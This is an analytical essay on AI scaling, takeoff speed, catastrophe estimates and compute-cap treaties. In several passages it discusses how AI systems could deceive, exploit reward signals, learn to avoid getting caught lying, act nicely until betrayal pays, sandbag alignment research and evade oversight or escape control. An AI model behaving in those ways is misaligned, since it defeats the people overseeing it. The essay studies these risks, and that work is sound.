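Byrnes has since revised his description of language models more than his forecast. In an interview in February 2026, he said "plateau" had never been the right word for their future, because they could keep improving in some respects and still never match the brain in others. He also supposed that he would have underestimated what they can do if he had been forced to guess earlier. But he still expected a new, brain-like kind of AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or less. In a note added to the essay in July 2026, he wrote that the long series of efficiency gains language models have needed, to the extent that it is real, results from their reliance on data and compute. He does not expect a brain-like system to share that reliance.

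### The Riemann hypothesis as a precedent

Byrnes argues that a far better algorithm could exist without anyone having found it yet, despite the rewards for doing so. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he names a few, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved at the time despite a $1 million prize. He argues that people may take a very long time to find a proof even if it turns out to be short and elegant.

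The Riemann hypothesis used to be an example of a problem that defeats everyone, but Alpöge and Claude have now proved it, which makes it a better example of a solution that arrives with little warning. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by Claude to prove the hypothesis, during which it improved a known result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The proof came just over three months later, after about six weeks of work, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

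There is less support for the idea that the solution was simple all along. The original proof ran to 17 million lines of code. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team cut it to some 76,000, so most of the length was unnecessary. But a readable version has been harder to produce. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has written a guide for the simplest case, which he describes as unfinished in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The guide is already 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. Alpöge expects the argument to become far simpler. For now, the proof shows that a solution can go undiscovered for 167 years, but it doesn't show that such a solution will be simple.

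The proof fits less well with Byrnes's view of who makes discoveries. He expected language models to help find the next paradigm only as ordinary research tools do, like a programming library. Alpöge chose the general approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. A language model might therefore contribute a lot to the search for a new learning algorithm too. This raises the chance that a company with large data centres, rather than a small group, will find the algorithm first. It doesn't make takeoff any smoother, because such a company would also have the most hardware ready to run the algorithm.

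The analogy is also weak because a mostly complete proof doesn't prove its theorem, whereas a mostly complete version of a good learning algorithm might already be a valuable product.

### Whether the early versions would matter

Christiano argues for gradual takeoff on the grounds that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and that the worse version is usually worth having. He told Yudkowsky that if an AI could transform itself and the world in a day, then years earlier another AI could have done it in a month, and the world would already have been transformed.

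He expects heavy investment to keep the steps small. Go programs improved sharply when a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, but a field with trillions of dollars invested in it has few such easy gains left. In his view, progress will still be at a familiar pace when AI overtakes human researchers, because its contribution at that point will be only about as large as theirs. AI might then take about a year to double its impact, then six months to double it again, then three. That would be very fast but would still leave time to notice.

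Yudkowsky denies that similar technology has similar effects. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but much less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies select for usefulness and would sell a half-capable system. This is a good reason to expect AI development to produce more useful intermediate stages than evolution did. But Yudkowsky's example still shows that a modest change to a brain can make an enormous difference.

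His better argument is that investors crowd into approaches that already make money, and a decisive prototype can appear outside those approaches. When a team of about 15 people at DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were spending billions on software, but no other team of that size and backing was trying to build anything like it. Trillions of dollars spent on language models make gradual progress likely in language models, but not necessarily in whatever replaces them. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest if the strong version is true, because then the money is going to the right method. Under the weak version, it still works if companies are already pursuing the missing idea, such as continual learning. It is weakest under the new-paradigm view.

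Events since 2021 fit Christiano's expectations better. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and heavy investment before anything drastic happened. Yudkowsky had expected regulation to keep AI from earning enough to attract trillions of dollars. But he also said that a dangerous prototype could still appear alongside a huge industry, so the industry's growth can't refute him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

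### Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He regards the massive investment in AI as evidence that favours a slower takeoff by about two to one. That would lower a 50% probability of Byrnes's kind of takeoff to 33%, but a 90% probability only to 82%. His other reasons for expecting a slower takeoff would apply even if language models turned out to be a dead end. He gave language models about a 65% chance of being the main route to general AI if it arrives before 2035.

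Greenblatt expects the first versions of a new method to be inefficient, so developers would first make them work on huge clusters, perhaps in combination with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much larger machine to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. A simple core idea wouldn't prevent this, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet people needed many years to develop one. Developers could also, he adds, have a brain-like system imitate people to get useful results sooner. Byrnes replied that imitation would hold the system back, since a person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means instead of simply repeating it.

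Another commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which must have been useful, so partial copies of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. A third objected that engineers developed the steam engine from cruder working machines, but someone copying a modern one part by part might have nothing that runs until they add the last part. Both arguments have some merit, and which one applies depends on the order in which researchers work out the parts of the brain's algorithm.

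Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised AlphaZero's strength at Go by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans, so the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

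How long takeoff lasts depends on how much compute the first useful version of the algorithm needs. If that version already fills the largest data centres, a further 300-fold increase in effective compute would take more than two years at the recent growth rate of about 12-fold a year, and a 40,000-fold increase would take more than four. If it needs only ten H100s, the machines for a 300-fold increase already exist, and a company could use them as soon as it saw a reason to. Byrnes's training run could grow 5,000-fold before it matched today's largest.

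Experience so far favours Greenblatt on this point. Developers have usually used a lot of compute to reach a new ability, then made it cheap afterwards. Karpathy, for example, matched GPT-2 for $73. But these cases all come from the same broad family of methods, and Byrnes claims that a different family would behave differently.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will take an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance that a smaller sudden advance, worth at least two years of ordinary progress or perhaps 400 times as much effective compute, will come before AI can fully automate AI research. The Transformer's estimated advantage at the 2023 frontier was larger, but it had built up over six years.

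## What each version implies for the probability of catastrophe

A view about scaling affects both how likely superhuman AI is to arrive by a given date and how dangerous its arrival would be. The two effects often pull in opposite directions, so it helps to write out the calculation. For each view, multiply

(probability that the view is true) × (chance of arrival by the date) × (conditional risk)

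and add the results for the strong version, the weak version and the new-paradigm view. The second and third factors assume that the view in question is true. Someone who thinks general AI may be impossible can add a fourth term, which equals zero.

The table leaves out the first factor and shows what each view would imply for 2040 if it were certainly true. The inputs are invented for illustration.

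| View | Chance of arrival by 2040 | Conditional risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong version | 90% | 15% | 13.5% |
| Weak version | 75% | 20% | 15% |
| New-paradigm view | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| New-paradigm view, lower conditional risk | 50% | 15% | 7.5% |

With a conditional risk of 50%, the new-paradigm view implies the highest probability of catastrophe of the three, although AI is least likely to arrive under it. At 15%, it implies the lowest. Arrival by 2040 is 1.8 times as likely under the strong version, so the new-paradigm view implies a higher probability of catastrophe than the strong version only if its conditional risk is more than 1.8 times as high, which means above 27%.

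Someone who gives the three views probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% gets a total of about 17%, or 13% with the lower conditional risk. In this example, whether the strong or the weak version is true makes little difference, since they differ by only 1.5 points. The danger of a new paradigm, which people know least about, affects the total much more.

The probability of catastrophe also depends on the cutoff date. With no cutoff, superhuman AI might be almost certain to arrive under all three views, which would then differ only in conditional risk. If 2040 passes without superhuman AI, the same person should raise the probability of the new-paradigm view from 20% to 39% and lower that of the strong version from 30% to 12%. Because conditional risk is higher under the new-paradigm view, the average then rises from about 25% to 31%, unless people have used the extra years to reduce the risk.

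Published estimates seldom fit neatly into this calculation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. These estimates are called p(doom), but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters. A p(doom) of 15% could also refer to either the conditional risk in the table's first row or the overall chance in its second.

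### Time, warning and the number of builders

Under the strong version, safety researchers already know roughly what kind of system they have to make safe, so they can use all the time before it arrives. Under the new-paradigm view, they may have more years but be able to use fewer of them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes guessed that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away. He also expects takeoff to last two years at most, so researchers would have to do most of their preparation while the new method still seemed unimportant. Byrnes tries to prepare this early by studying the brain.

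Roger Dearnaley's *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) estimates how much work is needed for alignment, which means getting an AI to want what its developers intend. Using rough calculations by AI models, Dearnaley put the safety and alignment work since 2001 at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle figure of 10,000. He guessed that the job was 10–20% done, which on the middle figure leaves 40,000 to 90,000 person-years. By the same rough methods, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. Dearnaley assumes superintelligence is 5 to 20 years away and doubts that the work will be finished by then. The inputs are little better than guesses, but they show why a later arrival helps only if work done in the meantime still counts. If a new paradigm made most of the work useless, the 10–20% would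 fall towards zero.

Weaker systems can give warning of what stronger ones will do. Under the strong version, the public uses a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and discovers faults that the developers missed. Byrnes expects no such series for a brain-like system. Tests would also be less informative, since a system that keeps learning could fail a test and learn the missing skill later. Scott Alexander expects more continuity, arguing on Astral Codex Ten that a new paradigm would most likely take over where language models stop working and continue progress at the same rate. If so, the leading companies would probably build it, and people would see it coming.

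Results from weaker systems can also be falsely reassuring. Experiments on how misbehaviour changes with scale are good evidence about larger models trained in a similar way, but they may provide no evidence about a system that learns differently.

The number of groups able to build the system matters because one careless group may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each group independently has a 1% chance of causing one, the combined chance is about 5% with five groups and 63% with a hundred. Under the strong version, only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, but others can soon match their results with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, it drops to a hundredth in a little over four years. Byrnes thinks that once the new method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence.

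The assumption of independence probably fails in Byrnes's scenario, because he expects the first superintelligence to be able to crush or outbid every rival. The danger then depends mostly on who builds it first, and with so many candidates nobody can be sure that it will be a careful group. Byrnes also thinks that an AI with long-term goals could get by without people after very little preparation, so he rejects the common reassurance that it would need them to run its power stations and chip factories.

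### Christiano's case for prosaic AI

The effect of a new paradigm on conditional risk depends heavily on whether today's safety research would apply to it. In 2016, the year before the Transformer appeared, Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for working on present methods even though a new paradigm might replace them. He asked researchers to concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, which would replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. In effect, he used the strong version as a planning assumption without needing to believe it, and put the chance of prosaic AGI only at more than 10%.

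His main reason was that people could start work immediately. If AGI will involve no unknown ideas, researchers can already see roughly what they will have to align. Having the finished system might make their work several times more efficient, but it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution. So if someone thinks prosaic AGI is plausible but can't find useful work to do on it now, that is a cause for concern and doesn't justify waiting.

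Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the details. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends on the network's design, and the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the one that people use. Researchers who work on that design now would be at most four times as productive if they knew the right design in advance.

Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later, partly because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. At that ratio, even a 10% chance of early arrival accounts for slightly more than half of the expected value of working now. AI is also most likely to use known methods if it arrives early. If AGI did need a new idea, Christiano expected it to share many techniques with AGI built using known methods, so some of the work would still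 apply.

He still worried about prosaic AGI because he expected a superhuman version to come from reinforcement learning, and nobody knew how to use reinforcement learning to make a system carry out human wishes instead of maximising something easy to measure. His example was an automated company trained to maximise profit. While the company was weak, the law could govern it and its shareholders would benefit, but a much stronger one might manipulate governments and escape its owners' control.

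The argument was right in one respect, because the most capable systems of 2026 did come from enlarging neural networks. But those networks learned first by predicting human text and only later through rewards, and this difference in training is central to the current dispute about safety. Even someone who took existing methods seriously in 2016 could not be sure which of them would matter most.

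### What Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) similarly bases Google DeepMind's approach on the assumption that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. Shah and colleagues defend this assumption in detail up to 2030, arguing that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency can plausibly keep growing at their recent rates until then. They add that companies have already invested in the chips and skills that present methods need, and that no rival method is close to maturity. They concede that rising costs could push investors towards a cheaper alternative.

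Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, as learning and search that use growing amounts of compute and data and better algorithms. DeepMind's assumption therefore covers both the weak and strong versions of the scaling hypothesis. It may even cover Byrnes's brain-like AI, since he classes that as a kind of reinforcement learning, and Shah and colleagues count AlphaGo as an example of the current paradigm. So the assumption could technically hold even if many of DeepMind's safety methods stopped working.

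The plan is much more robust to some failures than to others. If present methods stall before AI becomes dangerous, much of the research loses its relevance, but the risk it was meant to reduce also falls. If a new paradigm replaces them, many of the plans will "no longer be appropriate". Many people who doubt scaling expect a stall followed by a new paradigm. In that case the stall reduces the risk only temporarily, and its value depends on what safety researchers do with the time.

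Shah and colleagues also assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase. Progress can still be very fast in calendar time, because AI may do more and more of the research. Sudden improvements are tolerable if they are rare, confined to narrow skills and not too large. Their plan would be at risk if a model went in one step from being unable to do a wide range of tasks to doing them reliably.

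Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few cases in which a model's accuracy on a task jumped from chance to over 90%. They name two, a set of mathematical word problems and a test designed to trip up language models, and each jump involved roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. This is good evidence that progress is continuous within a known family of methods. It is much weaker evidence about a shift to a new family, and Shah and colleagues accept that a large enough paradigm shift could break the pattern.

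If AI capabilities improve without large jumps, developers can prepare for the next several steps without solving alignment for every possible AI. Some plan to use AI systems to help people judge the work of systems that people can't easily check alone, an approach called amplified oversight. An aligned system could then help align its successor, and so on. A jump over several steps would break this chain because the overseer would be too far behind the new system.

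DeepMind's safety plan also leaves some risks for later, including goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it learns new concepts while in use. DeepMind considered present models too weak at this kind of learning for the problem to be urgent, and thought it might not arise without significant changes in architecture. But the weak version predicts such changes, and Hassabis lists continual learning among the missing ideas. If DeepMind achieves continual learning, it may have to deal with goal drift at the same time. This is one reason to set conditional risk higher under the weak version than under the strong one, even if the new idea arrives gradually.

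### Byrnes's case that a new paradigm would be harder to align

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that brain-like AI would behave much worse by default than language models do. He starts with where a system's abilities come from. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next, and then it writes that. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" because nothing similar happens in a brain. When we hear people speak, we learn to predict what they will say, but predicting their words doesn't make us say them, and we copy other people only if we want to.

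He illustrates the importance of imitation with invented numbers. A network with random parameters might produce a correct proof of a hard theorem with probability 10^−50. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1%, training on human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30%. On a log scale, prediction accounts for about 95% of the improvement. The later stages mostly choose among behaviours the model learned from people, including ordinary human decency.

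A brain-like system would learn from people without picking up their motives. In Byrnes's example, an observer with no social instincts watches a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns what the man wants and what queuing gets him, but has no urge to join the queue or treat him fairly. Such an observer can understand people very well and still regard them as obstacles or tools. Byrnes expects this attitude in any system whose behaviour comes entirely from pursuing rewards, unless its programmers find a way to make kindness rewarding in itself.

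He thinks nobody yet knows how to write that reward. With language models, developers can train a second network to recognise good behaviour and use its ratings as the reward. This works because the training on feedback is gentle and keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Brain-like AI would need much stronger training to become capable at all, and strong training teaches an AI to exploit any gap between the ratings and what people want. For example, an AI rewarded whenever it appears not to have lied may learn to avoid getting caught lying.

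Continual learning causes more trouble because even if the system had good intentions when its developers tested it, it would go on forming new ideas and could become, in effect, a different system. Oversight by a weaker AI would also fail in many cases. Suppose the stronger AI has spent six months planning a new company. A supervisor that checks only one decision in a thousand can't judge that decision without knowing most of what the stronger AI learned in that time, and learning it may shift the supervisor's own aims too.

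Byrnes allows that alignment may be possible. He thinks the human genome builds compassion into the brain with the equivalent of perhaps a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are. Programmers could also write an AI's reward directly, whereas evolution shaped human behaviour less directly, through drives.

### How much would carry over

Ryan Greenblatt commented on *Foom & Doom 2* that training on human feedback, interpretability (reading a network's internal workings) and control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do) would transfer fairly easily to Byrnes's kind of AI. He also expects any shift towards it to pass through systems that use language models as components, so researchers would have intermediate versions to work on.

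Dearnaley is also optimistic because language models already contain much information about what people value, and any later system could consult one. An aligned language model could therefore help align a successor of a completely different design. That would solve an old problem, since nobody could write out human values by hand as a reward. But it doesn't make the successor care about the answers, and Dearnaley agrees that extinction would come from an AI that understood our wishes and didn't care about them. Using the language model's judgements as the reward brings back Byrnes's objection about strong training, and Dearnaley accepts that models can exploit flaws in such a judge.

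Some safety methods therefore seem more likely than others to work on a new kind of AI. Restricting an AI's access to computers and money doesn't depend on how it learned, although a much more capable AI might find ways around the restrictions. Interpretability should help with any artificial network, but researchers might have to rediscover what the network's parts do. Gentle training on human feedback depends most on the model having first learned to imitate people, so it is the method most likely to fail. Greenblatt and Byrnes have no brain-like system on which to test their predictions, so it is hard to rule out a risk of catastrophe anywhere from 15% to well above 50% if the new-paradigm view is right.

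### Should people who doubt scaling worry less?

General AI will probably take longer to arrive if present methods won't lead to it, so doubters have reason to worry less about the next few years. They can conclude that the overall risk is lower only if they also assume that whatever replaces present methods will not be much more dangerous.

Byrnes is the clearest counterexample. He believes that language models will never become superintelligent, yet when pressed in a February 2026 interview he put his p(doom) at 90%, with caveats about what such a number means. If we treat that as the risk given that his new paradigm arrives, and suppose it has an even chance of arriving by 2040, the chance of catastrophe by that route is 45%, more than three times the table's figure for the strong version. His doubts about language models contribute to his pessimism because he thinks imitation makes them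 fairly safe.

He also rejects the argument that language models can't become AGI, so they must be harmless and companies should develop them as fast as possible. He isn't confident enough that language models can't become AGI, and wants people to plan for the possibility that they can.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an exception to this pattern, with a view closer to the weak version. According to Dearnaley, he thinks superintelligence will need between zero and two more advances as significant as the Transformer. He still expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present knowledge. Any missing advance gives him little reassurance because he thinks that people may find it soon and that nobody knows how to align the result.

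The inference works for someone who expects present methods to stall and any replacement to be either far off or as safe as current systems. But that person needs separate evidence for the claim about the replacement, because the failings of language models don't show how long it will take to find a better system or how that system will treat people.

### Should believers in scaling worry more?

Believing in scaling gives people reason to expect superintelligence sooner, but it can also give them reason to think catastrophe is less likely once it arrives. Dearnaley assumes that superintelligence will be a language model, or similar enough to one for the purposes of alignment. His p(doom) used to be at least twice as high, and he attributes much of the fall to properties of language models. They understand human values and communicate in human language, which removes some of the dangers researchers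 feared when they expected AI to learn entirely from rewards. He still worries about the time left and wants the alignment field to more than double its growth rate.

Christiano is another exception. He took the possibility of AGI from known methods seriously long before most people did, but he was more optimistic than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, many of whom thought it would be almost impossible to align. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from 2019, he said we should start by assigning a low probability to any given problem destroying a tenth of the future's value. He also thought there were several "saving throws", or ways things could still turn out well after something went wrong.

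In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes contrasts his own camp with a larger, less pessimistic one that puts the probability of extinction at 5% to 50% if AI progress continues. He loosely associates the larger camp with Anthropic's staff and the effective altruism movement, and admits that his description is a caricature. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, gave an estimate of about 5% in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Comparing these estimates doesn't isolate the effect of believing in scaling, because the people who hold them also disagree about how hard alignment is.

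Byrnes thinks the larger camp's comfort is temporary, and he argues that the danger exists whether or not language models become superintelligent. If they continue to rely on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and somebody will eventually build superintelligence another way. If they do get far beyond it, it will be by choosing whatever actions achieve a goal, which he expects to make them ruthless too. He already sees signs of this in reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did.

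He explains the trend by dividing a model's behaviour into three kinds: lastingly nice, nice only until there is something to gain by betrayal, and openly bad. Suppose they make up 60%, 5% and 35% of the total. Training on human feedback removes the openly bad part but can't separate the other two, so their ratio stays at 12 to 1. Rewarding the model for succeeding by any means then favours the temporary kind of niceness. On this account, conditional risk under the strong version rises as companies put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, even if they never change paradigm.

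The weak point in the argument is the claim that going far beyond human knowledge requires ruthlessness. Humanity has greatly expanded its own knowledge without most people becoming ruthless. One commenter on the essay suggested that a model which had absorbed human social instincts through imitation might keep them as it learned to invent. Byrnes answered that the influence of the original text would fade over a long enough period of open-ended discovery, because the system would keep new ideas according to their results. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community certified as correct in November 2026, shows that language models can now go beyond known mathematics in at least some cases. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Byrnes means centuries' worth of discoveries with no human help, and a proof checker can reward good mathematics without revealing anything about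 the system's motives.

Believers in scaling also have to count the risk from whatever language models invent. Byrnes expects that AGI made from language models would soon discover the more dangerous paradigm, unless it were wiser and better at cooperating than people. Shah and colleagues hope that aligned systems would align their successors, but note that this requires systems that genuinely try to do the job well. Monitoring and access controls may stop a misaligned AI from causing severe harm, but they can't make it do good alignment research, and people may be unable to tell when it has deliberately done that research badly.

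## Limits on compute and limits on research

Governments could give safety researchers more time by delaying superhuman AI. They could limit how much compute developers use or limit research into better methods, and which limit works depends on what makes AI more capable. If capability comes from scale and methods stay as efficient as they are now, a cap on the size of training runs holds AI at roughly the level that the largest permitted run can produce. If better algorithms and data also matter, the cap becomes less effective each year, because a run of the same size produces a more capable model. If general AI comes from a new paradigm that needs little compute, its developers may never come near the cap.

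A cap on compute may not last even if the strong version is true, because that version allows any number of ideas that save compute. If the weak version is true, and general AI needs both a missing idea and enormous scale, a cap can still keep developers from reaching that scale after somebody has the idea. Under either version, how long a cap remains effective depends on how fast efficiency improves while the largest training runs stay the same size.

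### A draft treaty with a cap

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely.

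The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many, and 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Nobody can recall models whose parameters are already public, so the draft lets people keep using them but bans using more than 10^23 operations to train older models further. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval. The developer must show its code and data in advance, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.

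Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster couldn't easily break the main limit.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they cap compute instead. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce such agreements, lists four proposals for an outright ban, one for a cap at 10^24 operations, one for a cap at 10^25 and two for caps at 10^27. If efficiency triples every year, the gap between the lowest and highest caps equals a little over six years of progress.

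The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training outside monitored sites. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing whatever the coalition prohibits. Applied work, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons why a cap on compute would fail without them. First, the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Second, progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about two years' progress at once. Third, a paradigm other than deep learning would probably need far less compute.

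Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce these rules because so few people do the research. The leading companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives a speculative estimate that the agreement would cut the effort going into frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. Scher and colleagues also expect AI to be doing much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. They think inspectors would then have to check what existing models are working on, which would be much harder than detecting a training run.

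### What a cap of 10^24 would allow after five years

If methods become h times as efficient each year, then after T years a training run capped at 10^24 operations can achieve what would have taken 10^24 · h^T operations when the cap began. With h = 3, that figure grows 243-fold in five years, to about 2.4 × 10^26. According to Epoch AI, only a few models in 2025 had used more than 10^26 operations, so after five years the cap would permit the equivalent of that year's largest models.

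Forethought estimates slower progress at fixed compute, with efficiency doubling every 13 months. At that rate the cap would permit the equivalent of about 2.5 × 10^25 operations after five years, a tenth as much. The table also includes a slower rate, Byrnes's 30% a year for the core learning algorithm, and a faster one, the 20× a year that Scher expected in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published a month after the draft treaty.

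| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the cap permits after five years, in operations with the original methods | Years until a model that took 10^24 operations takes 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 18 |
| 1.9× (doubling every 13 months) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7.2 |
| 3× | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 |
| 20× | 3.2 × 10^30 | 1.5 |

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of rising efficiency in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The performance effect, shown in the second column, is that a given budget produces a more capable model. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of capability. The last column shows when a model that once needed all the compute the cap allows could be trained in a week on 16 H100s, without anyone's approval.

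The coalition could respond by lowering the cap. Its technical body may do so at once in an emergency, and the approved runs would help it notice when methods had improved. But if methods improved 3× a year, the coalition would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^21 operations within five years to hold ability constant, and a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could perform that many in three days. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

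The 20× rate probably overstates the problem, because it includes followers who learn from a leader's larger models. A cap would stop new leaders from training such models, though followers could still learn from the existing ones. Restrictions on research would slow the erosion further. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, cutting research effort to a tenth would reduce the five-year gain at 3× a year from 243-fold to 1.7-fold. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since researchers often duplicate one another's work.

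### Forethought's case for relying on the cap

Forethought argues that a cap would hold better than the draft assumes. Most of the past gain in pretraining efficiency seems to have depended on growing training runs, so efficiency should improve by less than 3× a year once the size of runs is fixed. Forethought concludes that this reduces the need to ban and monitor research.

The direction of this argument is right, but the 13-month figure is a poor guide to the pace. Nearly all the progress behind that figure came from the switch to Transformers. Forethought puts the gain from the switch at about 28× for runs of 10^17 operations, which suggests something like 60× at 10^18, the level at which it held compute fixed. That would leave only about 2.6× from everything else over eight years. At that pace, the cap would permit the equivalent of only 1.8 × 10^24 operations after five years.

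Another invention as important as the Transformer would change this at once. A cap of 10^24 operations would do little to reduce its value, because a cap on training runs removes only the gains that appear above it. This cap allows runs a million times larger than those in Forethought's calculation. The full 21,400-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues first estimated was for runs of about 2 × 10^23 operations, which the draft permits, subject to approval. Whether efficiency would double more or less often than every 13 months therefore depends on whether such an invention remains to be found.

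A cap on compute might not stop people from finding better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could still have produced half of them if limited to GPT-2's training compute, or to eight H100s. Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

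This is consistent with the evidence that large gains depend on scale. Barnett measured how much compute it takes to develop an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute an idea saves in a large training run. An idea can take little compute to develop and still save little until someone uses it at large scale. Barnett also counts minor adjustments and major inventions equally.

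### AI 2040 and the opposite policy

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes letting compute grow while governments slow algorithmic progress. Its scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training larger models under a ceiling on capabilities that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause, when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and keep those systems in guarded data centres to work on alignment. According to Forethought, the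 largest training runs grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035.

Alexander gives several reasons for not simply stopping. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid the missing 1.5% of chips might use them to achieve an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let a university's hardware train a dangerous AI, and then no country could trust an agreement, because anyone could hide a few machines. Slowing algorithmic progress would delay that point, while inspectors could still monitor progress that comes from larger data centres.

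Forethought doubts that governments can hold back algorithmic progress while compute grows a million-fold. A new method with a slightly steeper scaling law might give only a 2× gain at 10^26 operations but about a 63× gain at 10^32, where researchers would need little skill to notice it. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM, because it might be 100 times better, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. Larger runs may also make new kinds of algorithm worth using.

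Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the scaling laws is a small real example. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers found the correction soon after training runs became large enough for it to matter. He adds that finding it took a lot of expensive runs, so growth in compute may have both revealed the mistake and made the search possible.

Inspectors might still stop companies from using the methods they discovered. But if the deal broke down, either country could use those methods as well as the hardware overhang, and each new ban would add to the methods available.

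*AI 2040* also requires companies to make their research public, which makes it less profitable to look for secret algorithms. In the discussion after the announcement, one reader objected that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to reach superhuman ability on modest hardware, and wanted limits on publishing and teaching like those on nuclear weapons research. The AI Futures Project replied that such limits would have some benefits but would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and companies' safety claims. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew such an algorithm, each could secretly run it, so the deal would last only as long as both were frightened enough to hold back voluntarily.

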